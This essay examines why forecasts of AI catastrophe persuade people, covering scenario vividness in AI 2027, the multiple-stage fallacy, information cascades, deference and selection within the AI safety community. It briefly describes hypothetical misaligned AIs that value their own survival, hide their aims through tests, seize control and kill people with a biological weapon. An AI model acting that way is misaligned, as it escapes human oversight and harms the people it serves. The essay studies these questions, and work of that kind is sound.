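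In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for experts than for non-specialists, for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and for more detailed scenarios. LeCompte calls the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy "limited", and they covered only two topics. If the pattern extends to AI, the people most likely to overestimate the probability of a detailed story of enormous change are well-informed, open-minded readers who work through it carefully. The people who took *AI 2027* most seriously largely fit that description.

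Long stories may also persuade by absorbing their readers. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) calls this absorption "transportation" and defines it as a combination of imagery, emotion and focused attention. In its first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs that agreed more closely with the story. Many later studies have found a moderate correlation between absorption and beliefs or attitudes, averaging about 0.32. This evidence is weaker than that from the other experiments, because people could also become more absorbed in stories they already agree with. It also concerns beliefs in general, and a story can make someone more worried about AI without giving them a particular probability.

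### The exact path and the broad outcome

In *AI 2027*, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that would help with almost any goal, such as resources and survival. Lifland recalled giving this detail a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. By the conjunction rule, the whole story can't be more probable than that, even if everything else in it were certain. The story also requires a leaked memo, a particular committee vote, a treaty about chips and a biological weapon, so the probability of the exact path must be tiny.

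This is hardly a criticism, because the same is true of any detailed history, including the accurate ones. Nobody in 2020 could have given more than a minute probability to a full description of what AI companies and governments did in 2026. What matters is how much of the story can change without changing the outcome. The following statements run from the most detailed to the least:

- In 2030, after the US and China have moved their AIs onto shared chips, misaligned AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.
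- Misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.
- People permanently lose control to AIs by 2040.
- People permanently lose control to AIs at some point.

Each statement is at least as probable as the one above it, because it covers all the same futures and more. But a reader who finds the story gripping may give the first statement a higher probability than they would have given the third before reading the story. Critics can make a related mistake by rejecting the third statement because the treaty about chips is far-fetched. That is a good argument against the first statement, but a very weak one against the third.

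Lifland makes roughly the same distinction. He told AXRP that the team had to choose some way for the AIs to kill people and chose a biological weapon. But they think the result is "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything and people defer to them, meaning that the AIs would have other weapons if that one failed.

Even without the optional details, the broad outcome requires several steps. Somebody has to build AI capable of taking over, the AI has to have seriously wrong aims, its makers have to miss the problem or fail to fix it, and nobody must be able to stop the AI afterwards. If each step were 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, the outcome would be about 41 percent likely. Someone who thinks each step is "very likely" may not realize that the outcome, though alarmingly probable, is far from certain.

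### The multiple-stage fallacy

A sceptic can abuse this arithmetic by dividing a claim into many stages, giving each a modest-sounding probability, multiplying them, and concluding that the claim is almost impossible. People in the AI safety community call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The most common mistake is to treat the stages as independent when they share a cause.

Suppose a forecaster considers five developments in AI and gives each a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. But suppose they all depend on whether AI progress stays fast, which also has a 50 percent chance. Each development is 95 percent likely if progress stays fast and 5 percent likely if it slows down. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 39 percent, because they usually happen together or not at all. The correct method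 is to estimate how likely each development is given that the earlier ones have happened, as in the ten-step example above. But people find it hard to imagine a world where four surprising things have already occurred, so they go on giving the fifth the probability it seems to have today.

Whoever divides a forecast into stages also chooses how many there are. Five stages at 80 percent each give a total probability of 33 percent. If a sceptic splits each stage in two and assigns 80 percent to every half, the total falls to 11 percent, although nothing about the world has changed. A list of stages also usually describes only one route to an outcome. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a probability of 4 percent, the outcome has a probability of 40 percent, even though someone who examined each route separately would reject all ten.

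Tversky and Kahneman noticed this last problem in 1983. They wrote that judging probability by scenarios favours an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Each side in the dispute about AI doom can present the outcome it expects as the one with many routes. Someone with a high p(doom) can argue that survival depends on a chain of successes, since developers must get the AI's aims right, resist competition and keep thieves out, and a single failure may be enough for disaster. Someone with a low p(doom) can argue the same about an AI takeover, since the AI has to hide its aims through every test, win control of factories and weapons, and never be caught, while a war, a law or a chip shortage could disrupt the timetable at any point.

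Which of these descriptions is right depends on whether a single failure of control is recoverable, and probability theory can't settle that. It is the same technical question about warnings and irreversible mistakes that already divides the two sides. Pointing out the multiple-stage fallacy is a good reply to a careless calculation, but it doesn't show that the true probability is high. A sceptic can validly multiply the stages by using conditional probabilities and counting the other routes.

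### The dispute over scenario writing

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends concrete stories as a way of testing proposals. The test is whether a proposal's supporters can write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, something is wrong with the proposal. Trying to write one for "Beat China to AGI" shows that the slogan leaves out what the winner does with a one-year lead. Retraining displaced workers has helped in earlier waves of automation, but a scenario in which AI can also learn the new jobs shows why the comparison is weak.

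While writing a later scenario, the group found a hole in its own plan. It wanted the US and China to agree to pause before either had automated coding, but realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which did not yet exist. So it went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop them, and changed its real policy priorities to match. The group could easily have missed this gap if it had only argued for a treaty in the abstract.

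AI Futures Project also accepts much of the psychological case against its method. It warns that a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about, and that writing one can make them more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. It calls anchoring too much on a single story "perhaps the biggest risk". It acknowledges in a footnote that people who have written out a future in great detail may overestimate its likelihood because they find it easier to imagine than the futures they haven't written. Its remedies are outside reviewers, footnotes and more scenarios with different starting points. It claims that writing scenarios reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, but offers no measurements.

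We can't tell whether writing *AI 2027* made its story seem more probable to the people who wrote it. While they were writing, Lifland's median for AGI moved seven years closer to the date in the story, but Kokotajlo's moved a year away from it. AI also improved a great deal in those months, which alone could explain Lifland's change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, make the more basic objection that scenarios like this are meaningful only within one worldview. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, no committee vote in a particular month decides the future. A story built around such a vote therefore assumes that AI won't spread slowly, which is the main point in dispute.

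As an example, AI Futures Project places a law making AI companies liable for harm into the world of *AI 2027* and finds that it does almost nothing, because the company is racing a Chinese rival that is two months behind. That conclusion is sound for that world, but it doesn't help someone who expects companies to cause ordinary harms and face ordinary lawsuits decide whether to support the law. The group acknowledges this objection, but thinks a scenario is still useful because it lets people argue about which future is more plausible. That argument has to draw on evidence from outside the story.

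Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to sets of contrasting scenarios, which can include a slow and ordinary future. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, to an intelligence explosion, and recommends policies that hold up across the range. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* also recommends preparing for several futures rather than one, but points out that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely, which they can't learn from the scenarios themselves. Having several scenarios also doesn't make people's probabilities more accurate. Tetlock's experts considered many futures and came to overrate their combined probability.

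Writing a scenario is a good way to test whether a plan makes sense, but a bad way to estimate how likely a future is. Tversky and Kahneman held nearly the same view, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be "highly misleading" as the main tool for assessing probabilities. *AI 2027* is harder to defend than the group's policy tests because it was also presented as a forecast. Its best defence is that its date came from Kokotajlo's judgement and not from the story. Readers who based their own estimate of the date on the story could still be misled by it.

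### How far the experiments reach

The experiments show that people generally tend to overrate the probability of an event they have imagined or had explained to them, compared with one that is merely stated. None of the experiments tested readers of *AI 2027*, and most used statements of a sentence or two. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had constructed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life. A long scenario might have a stronger effect because it is absorbing, or a weaker one because it gives a critical reader more to doubt.

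The evidence on whether the scenario had this effect on its readers is mostly anecdotal. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone that there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, since the team had published probabilities spread over several years. The reader answered that plenty of other people also attributed high confidence to 2027. The vividness of the story may have given them that impression, but they could equally have got it from the title or a headline. To measure the story's effect, a researcher would have to ask people how likely they think it is that humans will lose control to AI, give some of them the full scenario and others the same claims in a few plain sentences, and then ask again.

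A large difference between those groups would be a reason to estimate the chance of the outcome separately from the story, though it would not show which group was closer to the truth. The original experiments suggest how to do this. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of people wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, the error rate fell to 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent when people also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 ways the next fifteen years might go, count those in which people lose control of AI, and then count how many of those resemble the story.

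## How people come to believe a forecast because others do

Someone who has never read *AI 2027* can still expect AGI around the dates it gives because people they respect do. Adopting a view for that reason, without assessing the arguments, is called deference. It is often sensible, since few people have time to check a forecast. But if enough members of a group defer, their agreement may rest on the evidence of only two or three people, even when every member reasons perfectly.

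### How an information cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who face the same decision one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An informational cascade begins when the next person does best to copy the earlier choices, regardless of their own evidence.

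Suppose the members of a club take turns saying aloud whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Yes and no start out equally likely. Each member has a different piece of private evidence, such as a test result or a conversation with an engineer, that points to the right answer two times in three. A member who finds the case evenly balanced goes with their own evidence.

The first member reports what their evidence suggests. If the second member's evidence agrees, they give the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second member goes with their own. Everyone listening can therefore work out what evidence the first two had. Now suppose both said yes, but the third member's evidence points to no. Each piece of evidence for yes doubles the odds of yes and each piece for no halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or two to one in favour. The third member therefore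 says yes, as they would have if their evidence had pointed to yes. This means the fourth member learns nothing from the third one's answer, faces the same choice, and says yes too, as does every later member.

| Evidence of the first two members | Probability | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone else gives the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone else gives the wrong answer |
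| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The third member starts afresh, as the first did |

A right cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, so the club ends up wrong one time in five. It also settles quickly, since the chance that no cascade has begun after ten members is (4/9)^5, or less than 2 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a member with balanced evidence tosses a coin. Under that assumption, the second member's agreement is weaker evidence because it may be only a coin toss, and the eventual cascade is wrong two times in seven.

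The club's 80 percent accuracy is better than the 67 percent each member could manage alone, but the club has far more information than it uses. If 101 members wrote down their answers before anyone spoke, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. When they answer aloud, the figure stays at about 80 percent however many people attend, because once a cascade has begun, nobody's own evidence affects what they say. The result also depends on the order of speaking, so evidence that comes in the order yes, yes, no, no leads everyone to say yes, while the same evidence in the order no, no, yes, yes leads everyone to say no.

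A respected first speaker can make the result worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research, calls such people "fashion leaders". If the members know that the first speaker's evidence is even slightly better than theirs, the second member will follow the first instead of treating a disagreement as a tie, and so will everyone else. The club's answer then depends only on the first speaker's evidence and is wrong nearly one time in three. The review mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges spoke before they knew what the senior ones thought.

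Cascades of this sort are easy to break. Members who understand the process know that a hundred identical answers may rest on two pieces of evidence, so they put the chance of yes at only 80 percent. One public piece of evidence for no, as strong as a single member's, makes the next member's answer depend on their own evidence again. The model therefore explains how a whole group can come to agree on a forecast, but not how its members become almost certain of it, which requires them to be mistaken about where the agreement came from.

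### Double counting

Suppose ten people read the same report on AI, and each finds that it triples the odds of some claim. A friend who has not read it thinks the claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of one to nine. The friend then hears from all ten readers. If the report deserves the weight they gave it, the friend's odds should triple once, to one to three, or a probability of 25 percent. But if the friend treats the readers as ten independent witnesses, the same report is counted ten times. The odds then grow by a factor of about 59,000, to more than 6,500 to one, or a probability above 99.9 percent.

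Readers usually add some evidence of their own, which the friend should count. If each of the ten also had separate evidence that raised the odds by a fifth, the correct multiplier would be 3 × 1.2^10, or about 19, and the friend should end up at about 67 percent. To work this out, the friend needs to know how much of each person's confidence came from the report, which people rarely volunteer in conversation.

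Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of overestimating how independently other people made up their minds. In several models of it covered by Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review, the earliest opinions get far too much weight, and each new person who agrees makes everyone more confident. A group can end up sure of the wrong answer. Modest contrary evidence would change people's minds in an ordinary cascade, but it doesn't in these models because people believe they already have a great deal of independent evidence.

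### A person's own assessment and their overall view

Forum writers in the AI safety community distinguish a person's "independent impression", or "inside view", from their "all-things-considered view". The independent impression is what the person concludes from the evidence and arguments they have examined, which can include other people's arguments if they find them convincing. The all-things-considered view also gives weight to what other informed people believe. Someone might think from the arguments alone that AGI will arrive around 2045, learn that several better-informed people expect it around 2030, and settle on 2037.

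A forecaster's overall view, which takes account of other people's forecasts, is usually the better guide to action, but a group that publishes only overall views hides how many independent sources it has. Suppose one of five forecasters has a median of 2028 and defers to nobody, while the other four, whose own assessments are all 2040, move halfway towards the first, to 2034. The published forecasts average about 2033, whereas the five own assessments average about 2038. The first forecaster has 60 percent of the weight in the published average instead of 20 percent. A newcomer also sees four people agreeing on 2034, a date that none of them would have reached alone. If the newcomer moves towards them and publishes the result, the next person will see five people who seem to support a date around then.

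Some forecasters already publish part of the information needed to avoid this. AI Futures Project lists the outputs of its timelines model separately from its members' all-things-considered forecasts. In January 2026, Lifland's overall median for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out ways AI would speed up its own development. Readers can see how far his judgement moved each date, but not how much other people's views influenced that judgement.

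### What members of the AI safety community report

The evidence on deference within the AI safety community is mostly testimony and argument. Some of the most specific testimony comes from Lifland, who reconstructed his past forecasts for AI Futures Project. His median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was "at least in part" because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

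This recollection is uncertain, and it doesn't show that Lifland deferred. He may have heard good arguments for short timelines from the people who held them. He gives other reasons for most of his other changes. In 2022 he moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because AI had done much better on two tests than he and other forecasters expected. In late 2024 he moved it to 2032 after seeing early results from the team's model and higher scores on RE-Bench, the set of research tasks.

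Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing. He added that recent events had probably shaped the intuitions that made the argument convincing. Colleagues ought to influence each other this way, but it means that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are not independent forecasts.

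Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, argued that the whole community might be double counting. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves, and that everyone was treating everyone else's view as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke asked people to name their sources, with phrases such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" (meaning Ajeya Cotra) instead of a bare "median 2040", and to ask how others arrived at their timelines when discussing them.

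A survey that accompanied the post partly supports this suspicion. In October 2022, 91 forum users named up to three sources they deferred to most on timelines. They most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, so someone who consulted all three had fewer than three independent sources. But many respondents said they relied on their own view, which doesn't fit a community that simply repeats ten people's views. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed a view of their own because their peers admire people who have one.

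A commenter on Clarke's post described what looks like a chain of deference from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to reach some new level of ability. When asked why they thought so, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Google's Demis Hassabis, so all of them may have been relying on one source. He was right, and AI reached that level about a year later, but the commenter complained that almost nobody could explain the reasoning.

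*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) is about p(doom) rather than timelines. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel accepts that people new to the subject should give weight to the views of someone who has studied it for so long, but thinks they should give Yudkowsky's no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk at length. He points to several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with extinction as the default result. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

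Garfinkel calls these examples "cherry-picked" and acknowledges that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction. The examples are a fair reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's probability on trust, but they don't refute his arguments, which Garfinkel recommends reading. Garfinkel also suspected that a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to prominent figures, sometimes at second hand through "deference cascades". He thought this was especially true of newcomers who didn't know how varied opinion was. He based this on his own impression and some anecdotes. He later wrote that a second version of the post would need to defend its main claim, about how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimates, more fully or leave it out.

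A forum member worried that Kokotajlo might start an information cascade by calling timelines of twenty years or more "long" without giving evidence of a consensus. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a serious problem, but thought they were one of the main reasons timelines in the community were as long as they were. When he polled readers of one of his posts, their own assessments gave notably earlier dates than their all-things-considered views. He also said that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet or were vague about their reasons, partly for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and that the wider public considered short timelines crazier than long ones.

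Kokotajlo called the poll weak evidence. It suggests that deference had moved his readers towards later dates, but they may have been right to adjust if the people they deferred to had reached those dates independently. The silence he described would be a problem even if nobody deferred too much, because people can't take account of views they never hear. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters then expected, so if there was a cascade on timelines in those years, it probably kept the dates too late. This is compatible with Garfinkel's suspicion, because deference could have made a community's dates too late and its p(doom) too high at the same time. People may defer to Cotra on timelines and to Yudkowsky on p(doom).

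### The case for deference

Nobody can check everything needed to form a view of AI doom from scratch, which includes trends in computing power, methods of training AI, the economics of research and the behaviour of governments. An amateur who tries to do this alone will probably do worse than one who roughly averages the views of several careful people. In the club, members who join the cascade are right 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who stick to their own evidence.

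Averaging forecasts works well because individual errors tend to cancel, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose each of 25 forecasters has a typical error (one standard deviation) of ten years. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is ten divided by the square root of 25, or two years. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all started from the same report, the typical error of the average is about 7.2 years. Adding more forecasters whose errors are equally correlated can never bring it below about 7.1 years.

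Deferring to others therefore makes a person more accurate, but it can hurt everyone who comes later by withholding evidence they could have used. A person can avoid most of this harm by acting on their overall view while publishing their own assessment and saying which is which. Some people in the AI safety community go further and recommend speaking only from one's own assessment, even if it is less accurate, because listeners learn more from it. But these assessments are not fully independent, since people who read the same forums and have the same friends encounter the same arguments and may never hear the best objections.

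A group can also reject an expert's view because the expert is a known critic of the group, which another commenter on Clarke's post called "anti-deference". The commenter's example was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose doubts about present AI methods might lead some people to expect AGI even sooner. People who react this way are still basing their view on someone else's, by moving away from it.

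### Where the model fits poorly

Members of the club reveal only a yes or a no, but real people also give reasons. A listener who follows the argument for a forecast can find mistakes that the date alone wouldn't reveal. This makes wrong cascades less likely but doesn't prevent them. According to the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people often pass on only some of the reasons they have heard. A wrong cascade can last forever even if each person learns the private evidence of the person just before them.

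Giving reasons can also disguise deference. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that people who hear "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may believe the reasons convinced them when they are actually trusting the speaker. Elsewhere in the discussion, Clarke wrote that adopting an argument because it is persuasive should not count as deference. Both points can be right, since some listeners may be persuaded by the argument while others trust the speaker. One way to tell them apart is that a listener persuaded by the argument would reconsider if it turned out to be wrong, even if the speaker kept the same date.

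A strict cascade usually can't form when people can give any number as their answer, because even slightly different evidence produces a slightly different answer, which later people can learn from. Someone with a median of 2034 who hears good news about AI safety or bad news about chips can move to 2035. The cascade model is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign an open letter or leave a job to work on AI safety. Timelines and p(doom) are closer to continuous, although people often round them or reduce them to labels such as "short". Double counting is the more likely problem for such numbers, because it can make people overconfident even when everyone reports an exact probability.

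Laboratory experiments give mixed support for the assumption that people reason as the model requires. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then participants took turns announcing which urn they thought it was and were paid for correct answers. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were rational. But *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) found little support for the idea that people weigh the evidence as the theory says. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better. People who follow their own private evidence make more mistakes, but they also reveal information that can help everyone who chooses after them.

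Outside the laboratory, new evidence about AI arrives all the time. Each new model is a public test of earlier forecasts, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their predicted dates both later and earlier in response. A community locked in a cascade would not revise its dates in this way. New models are a much weaker test of whether AGI would be catastrophic, so if the AI safety community has a lasting cascade, it is more likely to concern p(doom) than timelines.

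### What data would reveal a cascade

People can all make the same choice without being in a cascade. In a cascade, they would have made that choice whatever their own evidence was, whereas in a herd, some might have chosen differently if their evidence had been different. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices.

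In a similar study of AI forecasts, researchers could ask people for their own assessments, and the evidence behind them, before any discussion. They would then record whose forecasts each person saw, and ask again. If people whose first forecasts were 2030 and 2050 all finished at 2032, that would be strong evidence of influence. If they agreed from the start, the cause would be shared evidence, earlier influence or the kind of person who joins the group. To separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of an argument, the researchers could show some people a forecast with its author's name, others the same forecast without the name, and others only the reasons.

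Past forecasts could also help if researchers can find an influential forecast that changed for reasons other than news about AI. The errors that titotal found in the *AI 2027* timelines model in June 2025 nearly fit, since they concerned the model and not the technology. People who had examined the model would have had good reason to revise their dates. If people who had neither read the model nor heard about the errors moved their dates shortly after its authors did, they were probably following the authors. Researchers would need dated forecasts from both groups, and would have to account for whatever else happened in AI that summer.

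## Selection, shared outlook and the comparison with apocalyptic movements

A group may agree mainly because of who joins and stays. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about human-level AI, has this problem because everyone interviewed already accepted the risk from AI at least in part. Their answers help explain how worried people differ from each other, but they don't show how many well-informed people are worried.

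### What Ahmed and colleagues found

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a specialist in technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes this group as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

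Their main finding is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By then, the student's friends, career advice and evidence about AI all come from one network.

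In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many members had studied computer science, mathematics or physics and had read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because the subject seemed so urgent. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were earnest, and one of the main things they seemed to want was a place to discuss these ideas without being stigmatised. Some people wore effective altruism merchandise but said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community.

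The study can't show how much of the community's agreement comes from selection, because that would require knowing what members believed before they joined. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so we don't know whether this one depends on forums, mentors and sympathetic funders more than other young fields do. They began with the recipients of grants from the FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund, and this starting point may have made money look more central than it was. Ahmed is not neutral about the subject, having told Overthink that the public release of ChatGPT was "a marketing stunt".

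Navaie (2026) calls the Princeton study an ethnography and uses it to warn, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and so risks becoming a monoculture in which nobody notices a shared mistake. Navaie proposes eight rules for research, including registering hypotheses in advance, labelling conjecture, and commissioning at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent test of its central claim, although nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties.

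Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true rate of independent testing could be as high as 28 percent. The papers were about technical methods such as training models on human feedback, not the probability of extinction. Navaie also points out that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of a fault specific to the AI safety community. But the proposed rules would suit forecasts of catastrophe at least as well as they suit technical papers, since nobody can check those forecasts by repeating an experiment.

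### The feedback loop

Some effective altruists think their community has a feedback loop, in which people who find AI risk frightening are the most motivated to work on it. Those who stay become senior, decide which questions matter and fund projects that fit their outlook. Newcomers learn the subject from them, and the most alarmed newcomers stay too.

Recruitment can strengthen the loop. *Now What*, a forum post for people who want to bring others into AI safety, describes a popular argument that someone who recruits "two other people like me" has doubled their impact. The post objects that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would do the research. People who recruit others like themselves will also tend to recruit people who agree with them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who accept the conclusions despite being confused by the arguments.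 It also suggests this is less worrying because people may be able to do useful work without having their own view of why AI safety matters.

Selection alone can produce a field in which a large majority expects catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people study the arguments about AI separately, and 1,000 conclude that catastrophe is likely. If 30 percent of those 1,000 and 1 percent of the other 9,000 take jobs in AI safety, the field will have 300 believers and 90 doubters, so believers will make up 77 percent of it. If a third of the believers and two thirds of the doubters later leave, the believers' share will rise to 87 percent. Nobody has changed their mind, and 90 percent of the people who studied the arguments still don't expect catastrophe.

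In practice, funding has not simply gone to the most alarmed people. Ahmed told Overthink that those who are certain of disaster and want to stop AI development are not particularly well funded. Around 2020, Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, reportedly thought such a disaster fairly unlikely. The loop may therefore explain why so many people in AI safety take catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't explain near-certainty well. The loop also doesn't depend on a single funder. The FTX Future Fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

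People also changed their minds as AI became more capable. Ahmed recalled that many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when they saw what ChatGPT could do. Selection can't explain that, since these people were already around the community and had been unconvinced. Hinton came to his public warning after a career in AI research, not through a campus group.

Other groups select their members too. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everybody is less likely to take a job making it more capable, so who applied partly explains why an AI company's engineers are confident that things will go well. An outsider should give less weight to agreement within either group than to the same agreement among people chosen at random.

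### Bubbles and echo chambers

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two ways a group can become closed to other opinions. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant views, often by accident, because they get their information from friends who resemble them. In an echo chamber, members may hear those views but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Nguyen's definition also requires them to share some core beliefs, including those that justify this distrust.

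Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members expected criticism from outsiders and take it as confirmation.

A bubble can also make people overconfident even if all its members are honest and well informed. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers a group of trusted friends because they believe in it too. Each friend may have reached that belief independently, but their agreement is much weaker evidence for the diet than it would be in a group chosen for some other reason, because choosing friends who already believed in it guaranteed that they would agree.

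LessWrong does not fit the definition of an echo chamber well. Members publish attacks on the community's most influential claims, and other members reward them for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal for finding errors in their timelines model. Clarke's complaint about deference and Garfinkel's doubts about Yudkowsky appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers. Members of either forum evidently do not have to agree about doom.

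However, most of these critics had much in common with the people they criticised. They wrote in the forums' vocabulary, argued with probabilities and usually accepted that AGI was possible. Forum members can reward such dissent and still hear little from sociologists, economists or people who study the present harms of AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about the whole field, which built its own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems.

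A LessWrong user posted the abstract and introduction of the Princeton study, thinking that members would find them interesting. In the three comments that followed, one reader found the text hard to read and couldn't see its main point, another suggested reformatting abstracts, and the original poster explained that the paper was someone else's. Nobody attacked the researchers' motives, as members of an echo chamber might have done, but nobody discussed their findings either. This suggests that LessWrong is closer to a bubble with many gaps than to an echo chamber. Three comments are weak evidence, though, and smaller circles within the community may be more closed than the public forum.

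If members of the community explained all disagreement as ignorance, cowardice or bad faith, they would be moving towards an echo chamber, because no critic could get a hearing. The same is true of opponents who believe that everyone warning of extinction is secretly advertising AI, since they have a reason to dismiss every warning in advance, even from people with nothing to sell.

### The comparison with millennialism

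Critics often compare AI doom beliefs to religious prophecies of the end of the world. Scholars use "millennialism" for the expectation that a completely different order will soon replace the present one, often after a catastrophe. The sociologist James Hughes applied the idea to technology in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008). He sees the same impulse in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science or the nation rather than to prophecy.

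*Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a summary of Hughes's chapter, says that millennialist thinking can lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and to become fatalistic about reducing them. His account therefore applies to people who expect AI to bring paradise as much as to those who expect ruin. Hughes does not conclude that the dangers of technology are imaginary. He wants readers to know about these biases so they can separate a well-grounded assessment of a risk from its "psycho-cultural baggage". The chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited, so people who worry about extinction have had this criticism in their own literature since 2008.

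Others use the comparison to argue that AI doom beliefs are false. The argument needs something like the following steps:

1. Many movements have predicted an imminent end of the world.
2. Their predictions failed.
3. AI doom beliefs resemble those predictions.
4. Beliefs that resemble each other in this way probably have the same psychological causes.
5. Beliefs with those causes are rarely true.
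6. AI doom beliefs are therefore probably false.

Both premises are true, but the second is weaker evidence than it seems. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to count it, so people can only ever count the failures. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are more informative, but the failure rate depends on which predictions someone includes. Religious prophecies have done very badly, while engineers' warnings about dams and bridges have sometimes been right.

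The third premise is partly true. Many AI doom believers expect an enormous change within years, think most people haven't understood it, and urge others to act before it is too late. Many also think that superintelligence would bring something close to paradise if it went well. But they disagree openly about the odds, describe a mechanism that engineers can dispute, and mostly think that people can prevent the disaster. AI 2027, for example, includes an alternative ending in which a committee votes differently and disaster is avoided, while prophecies that God will end the world on a certain day don't usually include an alternative.

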